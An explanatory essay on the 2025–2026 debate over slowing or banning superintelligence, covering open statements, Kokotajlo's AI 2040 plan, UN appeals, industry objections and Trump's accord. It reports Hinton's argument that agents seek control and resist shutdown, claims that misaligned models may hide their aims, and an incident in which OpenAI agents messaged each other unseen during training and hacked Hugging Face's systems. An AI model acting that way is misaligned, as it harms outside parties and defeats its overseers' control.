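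In September 2025, more than 200 people, including 10 Nobel Prize winners and senior employees of frontier companies, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. They wanted binding international rules. Altman and Amodei, who had supported the earlier statement on extinction risk, did not endorse this call, according to Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis*.

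### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

A month later the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence, which is also one sentence long. According to Hardin, it sets two conditions for lifting the prohibition: most scientists must agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public must strongly support building it. Both would have to be met, so even a system that every scientist considered safe would stay prohibited if the public didn't want it.

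The signatories include the scientists Hinton, Bengio and Russell. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, signed alongside Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two of the best-known broadcasters on the American right. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama, also signed. Other signatories include Prince Harry and Meghan, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, Richard Branson, the actor Stephen Fry and the musician will.i.am.

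The organizers had good reason to want such a mixture, because a demand for public consent would have looked odd coming only from computer scientists. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, complained that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK", and the institute released a national poll with the statement to support the point. A mixed group also makes the demand harder to dismiss as partisan. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed, was one of Trump's earliest supporters, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. (Transformer's publisher receives donations from the institute.) Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on nuclear policy in Obama's White House, also signed. He didn't want the debate cast as a fight between "so called doomers and optimists", and few people would put Admiral Mullen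 or Glenn Beck in either camp.

### Losing control

Hinton argues that superintelligent AI could be dangerous even without malice. People give AI agents goals and let them work out the intermediate steps. Whatever its goal, a capable agent will tend to seek more control over its surroundings and try to avoid being switched off, because both usually help it achieve the goal. An agent much cleverer than people would also be good at persuading them not to switch it off. Hinton says he knows of hardly any case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. His one example is a baby controlling its mother, which took a lot of evolution to produce. In December 2024 he put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 30 years at 10–20%, based on personal judgement rather than a model.

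Bengio thinks researchers may be able to solve the problem. In Hardin's announcement, he asks scientists to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether by accident or through criminal use. In 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. If this works, it could help meet the statement's first condition.

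Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, are much more pessimistic. Yudkowsky refused to sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue roughly as follows:

1. Engineers don't write an AI system's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until its behavior scores well.
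2. Many different goals would produce the same good scores, so the system will probably end up with goals nobody intended. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and people invented contraception.
3. A superintelligence with even slightly strange goals would have a use for the energy and materials that people need to live, and could take them.
4. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one to try again.

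Under one proposed treaty, governments would monitor anyone who owned more than eight of the most advanced chips. As a last resort, they would bomb a data center that broke the rules.

The fourth step seems to me the crux, since many technologies begin with designs that go wrong. If weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones, engineers can practice on them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that this is enough. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argues that a clever, badly aligned system might recognize its situation and hide its aims until it no longer needed to. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident supports both views. OpenAI learned only after the attack that its models had been able to share messages during months of training, but it did find out, and nobody was hurt. The four steps make a good case that catastrophe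 is possible and a weaker one that it is nearly certain. But even Hinton's 10% would be enough for a government to want a ban.

### Consent, dignity and work

Critics say that if a company exposes everyone to a danger, everyone should have a say in whether it goes ahead. This argument from consent doesn't depend on the risk being high. Russell points out that the developers themselves see a significant chance of extinction, and Bengio wants the public to have "a much stronger say". Companies could answer that nobody voted on the car or the internet either, though that reply is weaker for a technology whose makers say it might kill everyone.

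Religious leaders have objections that would apply even if AI worked exactly as its makers wanted. In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a letter of authoritative teaching, to AI. According to Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, he wants people to confront the technology before it weakens human relationships, critical thinking and peace. The 82-page letter also covers labor, autonomous weapons and the power of a few corporations. Leo took his name partly in honor of Leo XIII, who wrote an encyclical on workers' rights in 1891, during an earlier industrial upheaval. Leo XIV's call to "disarm" AI does not clearly mean that development should stop, and strict regulation might satisfy him. However, Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, signed the call for a prohibition.

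The evangelical signatories also differ from one another. Moore calls smarter-than-human machines immoral as well as dangerous. Walter Kim objects to racing toward them without "clear and morally informed parameters", which leaves room for building them under better rules. Both want AI that relieves suffering, and Moore wants people to develop such tools rapidly. Harari and Fry argue that superintelligence is unnecessary because narrower tools could provide the benefits. Narrower tools may provide many of them, but nobody knows how many cures would need a more capable system.

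### Private power

Senator Bernie Sanders worries mainly about who will own AI. He argues that a few billionaires are building it to replace workers and keep the gains, and he has called for a 32-hour week without loss of pay and a tax on companies that automate jobs. In October 2025 his Senate staff warned that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. They got the figure by asking ChatGPT to assess occupations, so it deserves little weight, but his argument about ownership doesn't depend on it.

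Bannon, who is on the nationalist right, also attacks the technology billionaires. He warns of "technofeudalism", in which a small elite rules over everyone else, and complains that a nail salon in Washington faces more rules than the most dangerous technologies in history. In 2025 he fought a Republican attempt to stop states from regulating AI. He also objects to transhumanism, the aim of using technology to improve or surpass human beings, and wants to cut China off from American technology.

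### One remedy, incompatible reasons

These people can all support a ban while wanting different things from it. The table shows roughly what might change each group's mind.

| Objection | What might remove it | Do the 2025 conditions require it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI may escape control | A design that scientists trust | Yes |
| Nobody asked the public | Clear public support | Yes |
| AI may degrade human life and work | Limits on how people use it | No |
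| A few companies hold the power | Different ownership or strong public control | No |

These critics of AI development have different objections. If scientists agreed on a safe design, most voters wanted it, and one company owned it, Bengio's main objection would be gone, but Sanders's would remain. Sanders might be happier if the government then took over the company, but Bannon could face a state with even more power than the billionaires. Yudkowsky would expect the machine to kill everyone, so he would care very little who owned it.

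This variety of reasons makes the coalition better at blocking superintelligence than at deciding what should replace the race. Opponents who refute the extinction argument still have to answer the arguments about consent and power. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has described how people with different principles can settle on the same decision, as legislatures often do. But a company could split the coalition by offering profit-sharing to one part of it and better safety tests to another. Not every signature supports every argument, either, since Bannon's distrust of billionaires, for example, isn't evidence about whether engineers can control a superintelligence.

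### A plan to delay superintelligence to 2040

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published the most detailed plan for a long slowdown in July 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its authors offer it as a recommendation and not a prediction. The agreement, which they call Plan A, has four principles:

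1. Buy time. Governments prohibit rapid, automated self-improvement, so that AI research continues at something like its historical pace.
2. Publish the research. Companies disclose how they train and align their models, though customers' conversations stay private. In Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, Kokotajlo says this covers "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model.
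3. Spread AI widely. Companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, so that no company or government has a monopoly.
4. Keep progress reversible. If the agreement collapses, each side can disable or destroy the computing power that the other has added since it began.

The last principle deals with the data centers that companies would go on building during the slowdown. If the deal failed, the companies would resume the race with far more computing power. A stock of chips that doubled every year, for example, would be 32 times as large after a five-year delay. Kokotajlo expects an increase of 10 or even 100 times. He suggests giving the rival control of kill switches, or putting new data centers in third countries. American companies might build in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could destroy the buildings without starting a world war.

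Inspections would depend on AI computing being concentrated in large data centers. According to 80,000 Hours, these hold about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI, and governments could declare and monitor them. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and equipping each new data center would add perhaps 0.1–1% to its cost. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the other countries would check that it did.

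In the scenario, governments pause AI development in the mid-2030s, once AI outperforms the best human experts. Huge numbers of these systems then work on alignment, and the pause can last indefinitely if they don't succeed. Building these systems would arguably break the 2025 prohibition, at least under Hardin's broad definition of superintelligence. So the plan would allow, and even depend on, machines that the statement's signatories want to forbid.

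The word "slowdown" is also misleading, because under the plan the economy grows by about 85% in a single year in the early 2030s, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Governments cap further growth, sell permits for computing power and share the proceeds among citizens. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. People who want a slower AI industry to protect their jobs would receive generous payments under the plan, but it would do little to protect those jobs.

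Its authors see a 5–20% chance that the plan, or something like it, will be adopted. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if that happens. Those figures imply a 4–17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo still thinks the alternatives are worse. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he compares the cooperation he wants to that of the US and the Soviet Union in World War II, when officials coordinated constantly while their governments spied on each other. He now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One such rule might reserve 80% of a company's computing power for customers and leave 20% for research.

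### World leaders at the UN

Most heads of government have asked for much less. On September 21, 2026, as the UN General Assembly gathered in New York, the leaders of Finland and Norway released a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories come from 20 countries and the European Commission, and include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. (Aguirre gives the number of countries as 22, but seems to have counted signatories.)

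The leaders want mandatory testing before companies release models, independent evaluators, and shared reports of serious incidents. Three months before the red lines campaign's deadline, they also ask UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI reaches certain levels of capability. The text mentions warnings that development may outpace people's ability to manage it, but the leaders don't ask anyone to slow down. The US and China did not join, as The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) reported, although both had signed the Bletchley Declaration.

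António Guterres, the outgoing UN secretary-general, had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). In his last address to the General Assembly, on September 22, he called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, as Aguirre reported. He also called for independent oversight and told delegates that the danger was "technology without accountability".

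China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that other leaders talked about different problems. President Lula of Brazil condemned a handful of companies for promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries". South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, feared that AI would deepen inequality. Emmanuel Macron wanted governments to be able to audit models for themselves, but said that France intended to take part in the race. Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and promised to "encourage it, not rein it in". A campaigner could fairly claim that AI safety dominated the week, but not that the world's governments had agreed to slow down.

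### Who has to prove what

The proposals differ most over what should happen when nobody knows whether a system is safe. The 2025 statement would keep the ban in place until experts reach a broad consensus, so a 60–40 split in favor of a design would not lift it. Under pacing, work normally continues while companies test their models and outsiders check the results.

Some proposals fall in between. On September 3, 2026, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws asked companies to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify. They want the companies to cooperate until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" their race for capability (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The word "demonstrably" puts the burden of proof on the companies, but the legislators also leave the companies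 to negotiate the test. Aguirre wants governments to make developers guarantee that a system is safe and controllable before they develop it, and again before they release it. He would also halt recursive self-improvement and make executives criminally liable for significant harm.

Drug regulation is a partial comparison. A company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, but it can first make the drug and test it on volunteers. A ban on *developing* superintelligence rules out the equivalent of those trials, so scientists would have to reach their consensus from theory and weaker systems, which may be impossible. Supporters of the ban can reply that nobody can confine a superintelligence's side effects to a few hundred volunteers.

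Each rule can also fail in a different way. An unnecessary prohibition delays cures and leads to deaths, while pacing fails if a dangerous model passes its tests. If Kokotajlo is right that models could hide their aims, the second failure is quite likely and may be permanent. This is the best reason to put the burden on developers. For someone who trusts the tests, pacing looks like the better choice.

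### Can anyone enforce it, and do the signatures matter?

Plan A answers the objection that a slowdown is unenforceable by arguing that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the legal projects. In *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, Buteau expects skeptics to doubt this, because years of published research could let a small, hidden data center do what once took a giant one. That is a serious problem for a plan that requires companies to publish their research, but less so for a short pause, since methods would have less time to improve. In either case, inspectors can't start work until the US and Chinese governments agree to admit them.

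The statement's conditions are vague. It doesn't specify how many scientists make a broad consensus, who would count them, or whether "public" means Americans or everybody. A company and its critics could each commission a survey and claim that the results supported their side. Russell describes the statement as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", and it's reasonable to leave definitions to the people who draft a law. But they would have to set thresholds and decide who determines whether those have been met, and some of the signatories would probably dislike the result.

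Celebrity signatures don't show whether superintelligence is dangerous. Even Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's don't settle the question, because other eminent researchers disagree, including Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them. The famous names are better evidence that concern has spread beyond computer science, but the organizers sought them out, so they don't represent the public as a random sample would. They also attract attention, and Bloomberg's headline about the statement named Prince Harry before Hinton.

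## The case against slowing down

Opponents of a slowdown also give different reasons. Some think AI will do so much good that every delay is a loss, and some fear that China would take the lead. Others think the danger is mostly imaginary, or that AI companies can deal with it on their own. A person can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest. Amodei, for example, takes competition with China as seriously as many opponents of his plan do.

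### Delay costs lives

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, made a moral case for speed in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023, seven months after the pause letter. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventing the AI that would have saved those people is "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023). Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) described most of the manifesto as an expression of faith in technology and dislike of regulation.

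The argument has four premises:

1. AI will help people find cures and prevent accidents sooner than they otherwise would.
2. Slowing the most capable models delays those benefits.
3. People whom AI would have saved die in the meantime.
4. The extra time does not prevent an even larger number of deaths.

Andreessen's argument leaves out the fourth premise. A reply in Fortune (2023) the next day asked about the lives AI could end, and whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in medicine. The second question was fair in 2023 but is less fair now, because the general-purpose models whose development campaigners want to slow have begun to do biology. In September 2026, for instance, Anthropic said its model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system.

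A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing premise. About 62 million people die each year. If future AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a slowdown that postponed this by a year would lead to about 6 million more deaths. Around 8.2 billion people are alive, so lowering the chance of human extinction by about 0.08 percentage points would save as many lives on average, and any larger reduction would justify the delay. Someone who thinks the risk is zero will still side with Andreessen, but for someone who accepts Hinton's 10–20%, a year of safety research that removed a hundredth of the risk would be enough.

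More recent opponents of slowing down talk less about murder than Andreessen did and more about optimism. In an open letter in July 2025, Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" that would help them pursue their own goals, although he admitted that it would raise new safety concerns. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI companies use. In January 2026 he complained that "very well-respected people" had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative", according to TechSpot, though he said it was too simplistic to dismiss either side entirely. Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026) reported his worry that constant pessimism scares people away from investing in AI that would be safer and more useful.

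The warnings don't seem to have scared investors much. Basu (2026) noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that by late September, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. AI stocks slipped on the Monday after Amodei's first pacing essay, so a real slowdown might well reduce investment, but the warnings alone had not.

Amodei thinks people get perhaps 5–10% of the value existing models could provide, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). If that is roughly right, doctors and businesses could keep gaining from AI for years while companies trained new models more slowly. The figure is only his guess, and some cures may need a model that doesn't exist yet. Still, Andreessen's argument is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a delay of a few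 months.

### A slower America loses to China

President Trump told reporters on September 13, 2026, "Whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Andreessen had made the same point in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, which called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more careful version of the argument in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Unlike Trump, he takes the loss of control seriously. He argues that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, and that only a country with a comfortable lead, not one of just weeks, could give up some of that lead for safety. He concludes that the US should move fast and guard its secrets now so that it can be careful later.

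People who make this argument assume that coming first brings a lasting advantage, that China is close enough to overtake the US, and that China would keep going whatever the US did. They also assume that a Chinese victory would be worse than the risk of the US hurrying. An AI that nobody can control would be just as dangerous if the US built it, so whether people accept the last assumption depends on how likely they think it is that hurrying would produce such an AI.

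How quickly a slowdown would use up the American lead depends partly on the size of the lead and how much the US slows. If the US is eight months ahead and China continues at full speed, a complete US pause would use up the lead in eight months.

| American speed | Time until China catches up |
|---|---|
| 80% of normal | 40 months |
| 50% of normal | 16 months |
| Full stop | 8 months |

At 80% of normal speed, the US loses a fifth of a month of its lead every month, so an eight-month lead would last 40 months. A mild slowdown therefore leaves a good deal of time for diplomacy, while a complete halt leaves very little. The table probably overstates how fast China would catch up, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have less to copy if American progress slowed.

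The evidence on China's position supports some of the worry. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI models, calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best models that American companies sell to the public. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months for models that anyone can download. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the true gap is probably larger. Much of the gap depends on chips. A US rule that took effect in November requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times, the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to such data centers entirely.

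Someone who fears a Chinese victory could favor selling China fewer chips instead of going faster. Amodei wants this, while Huang has lobbied for the right to sell. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The decision is hard to reconcile with the view that the US can't slow down for even a few months.

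There is less evidence on whether China would cooperate. In his posts of September 14, Trump claimed that Xi Jinping, China's president, had recently declared that his government wouldn't obstruct AI. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) points out that Trump didn't say where Xi had declared this. Other evidence suggests that China might cooperate. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the US announced a dialogue with China on AI, and two months later Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". China's own account said that AI should remain under human control.

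None of this commits China to slowing down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put that in a written statement. The Chinese government is willing to talk, which counts against the claim that it would reject any limit. Nobody knows whether it would accept a verified slowdown, because the US has not publicly offered one.

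### The danger is exaggerated

Huang put the chance that AI will end the world by 2030 at zero. Days earlier, he told the All-In Summit, a technology conference, that predictions of the end of the world were "not grounded in science" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*). He also praised Jacob Coxon's courage in speaking out, so he doesn't think every warning is dishonest.

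*黄仁勋发声* (龙, 2026), a Chinese-language report on the summit, lists the predictions that Huang cites as failures. Someone predicted that AI would replace radiologists within five years, but the world now needs more of them than ever. Others thought that GPT-2 and Llama 3 were too dangerous to release. Huang is right about these. He also mocked the prediction that AI would write 90% of code within 6–12 months, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so that forecast was premature but not foolish. He said that another prediction, that half of entry-level jobs would disappear within 6–9 months, had failed too. But the best-known warning of this kind, from Amodei in May 2025, gave a range of one to five years, most of which has not yet passed.

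A record of bad forecasts is a good reason to distrust exact dates, but it doesn't bring the risk down to zero. Forecasters have also underestimated progress. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress.

#### LeCun's technical objections

Yann LeCun, Hinton and Bengio's fellow prizewinner, has given scientific reasons for dismissing the danger. In October 2024 he told The Wall Street Journal that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He makes three main points:

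1. Intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. In a 2019 essay, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people and other animals evolved their drives for survival and power, whereas engineers choose what a machine wants.
2. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can't reach human-level intelligence, because they lack a proper understanding of the physical world and can't plan. LeCun often said that they were less intelligent than a house cat.
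3. Engineers can't make a machine safe before they know its design. He compared early work on controlling superintelligence to worrying in 1925 about how to control jet airliners.

He supported the second point with a calculation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of introducing an error that later tokens can't correct, and these errors are independent, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens would almost never be correct.

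This argument is out of date because it assumed that a model can't recover from a mistake. Newer models check their work, notice errors and start again. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents had written in 11 days under one researcher. A single uncorrected error would have made the proof fail. LeCun's wider claim, that language models alone will never match people at everything, is still open, partly because the newest systems combine language models with tools, memory and other kinds of training. He left Meta in late 2025 to build a different kind of AI, so he now has a commercial stake in being right.

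His point about dominance also holds up, but it doesn't answer Hinton's argument that control is useful for almost any goal. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, the agents broke into other people's computers without showing any sign of an instinct for power. The turbojet comparison holds up less well, because researchers in 2026 can study existing models that cheat and deceive instead of guessing about a machine that nobody has designed.

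#### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even very capable AI will change the world gradually and that people can stay in control of it. Their argument doesn't depend on LeCun's claims about what language models can't do. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they don't mean trivial.

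"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes between inventing a method, building a useful product with it and getting people to adopt the product. Adoption is usually the slowest of the three. Factory owners took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because they first had to redesign their factories around it. Adoption is slower still when mistakes can kill people, as in medicine. The paper therefore argues that sudden leaps in AI's capabilities don't cause equally sudden leaps in its power to affect the world, so society has time to notice problems and respond.

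"AI as Normal Technology" also questions whether superintelligence is a useful idea. It argues that what matters is power over the world, which depends on tools and permissions as well as intelligence, and that people can refuse to grant those permissions. It calls on governments to invest in resilience, for example through incident reporting, whistleblower protection and better cyberdefenses. It opposes trying to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands, because that would concentrate power and leave society more fragile if the restrictions failed.

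One of their predictions already looks wrong. They expected AI to far outperform people, as it does in chess, at few real-world mental tasks. Mathematics is now a clear exception. By one count on the forum LessWrong, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the field's 100 most-discussed open problems in six months of 2026, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a whole year was four.

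Their claim about slow adoption has held up much better. Fortune reported Census Bureau figures in December 2026 showing that only about a quarter of American businesses use AI. In a McKinsey survey that summer, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. (The slow pace also weakens Andreessen's argument, because if hospitals take years to adopt new tools, a short delay in training the next model will cost fewer lives.)

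Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest when applied to the AI industry itself. Companies like Anthropic and OpenAI build the models, adopt them at once and use them to do AI research, so the usual delay between invention and adoption hardly applies. Amodei and Kokotajlo expect trouble to start at these companies. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that organizations won't give much freedom to unproven systems also seems doubtful there, given how long OpenAI overlooked its agents' message board. They could be right about nearly every hospital, bank and law firm and still be wrong about the handful of companies that matter most to the question of slowing AI.

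According to 龙, Huang responds to this worry by saying he thinks people have turned the term "recursive self-improvement" into a weapon. For him it describes ordinary engineering methods, such as learning from experience and training on synthetic data. He says a company can do this internally as long as it tests the product before release. But the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, long before any customer could have used them, so a check at release comes too late for that kind of accident.

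### Companies can make AI safe on their own

Zuckerberg agrees that a company should slow down for as long as it needs to when it finds a problem, but he doesn't want companies to do it together. In an interview with NBC News he said, "I don't think that we need some kind of industrywide coordination," according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

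Zuckerberg gives two reasons to expect that companies will. Customers don't want agents that ignore their instructions, so alignment is good for business. Companies also face "significant liability" for harm, as ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reported. Meta had held back its own agent, Muse, for several months because of safety concerns, and Zuckerberg noted, presumably as a criticism of Amodei, that it hadn't waited for its rivals to do the same.

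Huang broadly agrees. At another conference in September he said that a company with an unsafe product should pause and fix it, and that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safety a false one. According to Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, he later told CBS News that the industry should go as fast as possible, whatever anyone else did, but should never ship products before they are ready. (He made the pause remark at the All-In Summit on September 14, so he hardened his tone within days rather than weeks.)

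Some evidence supports the case against slowing down. In September OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it did poorly in alignment tests, and Anthropic later postponed a training run. No law required either decision. Coordinating a slowdown also carries a legal risk. Zuckerberg cited liability and competition when he refused to join the pacing effort, and plaintiffs are now making a similar argument in an antitrust suit against four of Meta's rivals, according to *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026).

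Companies have a commercial incentive to make agents behave well, but it doesn't cover every kind of harm. A customer will notice if an agent books the wrong flight, but she may never notice if it breaks into somebody else's server to finish her task faster, and she might not mind if she did. The victim of OpenAI's agents was Hugging Face, not a customer. Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside the transaction an externality, and markets are usually bad at preventing those.

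Liability covers outsiders in principle, since victims can sue, but a company can't pay more than it is worth. If an accident caused ten times that much damage, the threat of a lawsuit would reflect only a tenth of the harm. It wouldn't deter a company from risking extinction, since no one would be left to sue. Liability therefore works better for ordinary accidents than for the disasters that worry Amodei.

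Zuckerberg is also poorly placed to make this argument. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of state attorneys general that it had misled consumers about the harm its social media platforms could do to children. The settlement doesn't prove the claims, but customers kept using those platforms for years, which suggests that demand can stay strong while a product causes serious harm. OpenAI's record doesn't support the argument either. On September 29 The New York Times reported that its executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

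Huang himself suggested a remedy in June 2025, when he told reporters in Paris that people who want AI to be safe should develop it in the open, rather than in a dark room while asking everyone to trust them. Embedded evaluators would at least let an outsider observe the work. Companies could accept them without agreeing on a common speed, so they are easier to reconcile with Zuckerberg's position than a slowdown would be.

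### From "hoax" to auditors

Trump has used parts of all these arguments, and his emphasis shifted several times between September and December 2026. His position in June was less simple than his later posts suggest. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order from that month, rejects "overly burdensome regulation" but also asks companies to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* called this a fundamental change from the earlier hands-off approach. A safety advocate told NOTUS that it was "an immense shift" in tone.

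On September 13, the day after Amodei's essay, Trump said "we can put guardrails" on AI, but complained that "negative forces" were raising things that wouldn't happen. The next morning he posted that AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers. He also asked why industry leaders would want regulation that could bankrupt them.

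Later that day, Trump phoned Huang, who was on stage at the All-In Summit, and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". He called data centers the oil of the next 20 to 25 years, Kobie (2026) reported in *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call*.

Trump's use of the word "hoax" showed his supporters how to classify the issue. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) observed that he had already used it for the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. His adviser David Sacks had prepared Trump's supporters for this message by describing a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. People who accept this framing don't have to assess the technical evidence about AI agents, because they can judge a claim by whose side the speaker is on.

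#### The Accord and a new name for AI

Two weeks later Trump brought the heads of the AI companies to the White House. On September 29 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump compared it to a constitution and called it "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

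The signatories described the same page differently. Amodei called it "a start", whereas Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence in the technology and that the White House was considering giving the commitments legal force. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump planned a 10-person board to oversee safety and that he backed the rapid expansion of data centers at the same event.

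On the same day, the president ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and asked Congress to write the new term into law. The order did not change the legal definition of AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Researchers and campaigners still use "superintelligence" to mean machines that outthink people, but the government's term now also covers ordinary chatbots. That could easily confuse voters. They may think a bill to ban superintelligence would ban all AI, or that a promise to make "Super Intelligence" safe is about far more advanced AI when it may only concern a customer service tool. The new name also sounds like praise, which would presumably please a president who wants people to be optimistic about AI.

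On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the US far behind China. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". On December 3 the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Reuters reported that deadline and a second one, January 31, 2027, for minimum standards for internal controls.

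The table shows the frame at each stage. Trump rarely spelled out all four parts, so some entries are inferences from what he or the White House announced.

| Date | Problem | Cause | Villain | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 14 | The US may lose its boom and its lead | A false alarm | Democrats and AI executives who want rules | A strong president |
| Sept. 29 | People may not trust AI | Safety failures at companies | Nobody | Voluntary controls and audits |
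| Oct. 4 | AI needs the government's attention | Unclear | Nobody | A task force under the intelligence director |
| Early Nov. | AI carries risks, but so does falling behind | Unchecked AI or excessive rules | China, as a rival | Guardrails that keep the US ahead |
| Nov. 19 | AI has "bad elements" | Unclear | Supporters of strict rules | Careful management without "robust regulation" |
| Dec. 3 | Nobody outside checks the companies | Weak or untested controls | Nobody | Safety teams and auditors by a fixed date |

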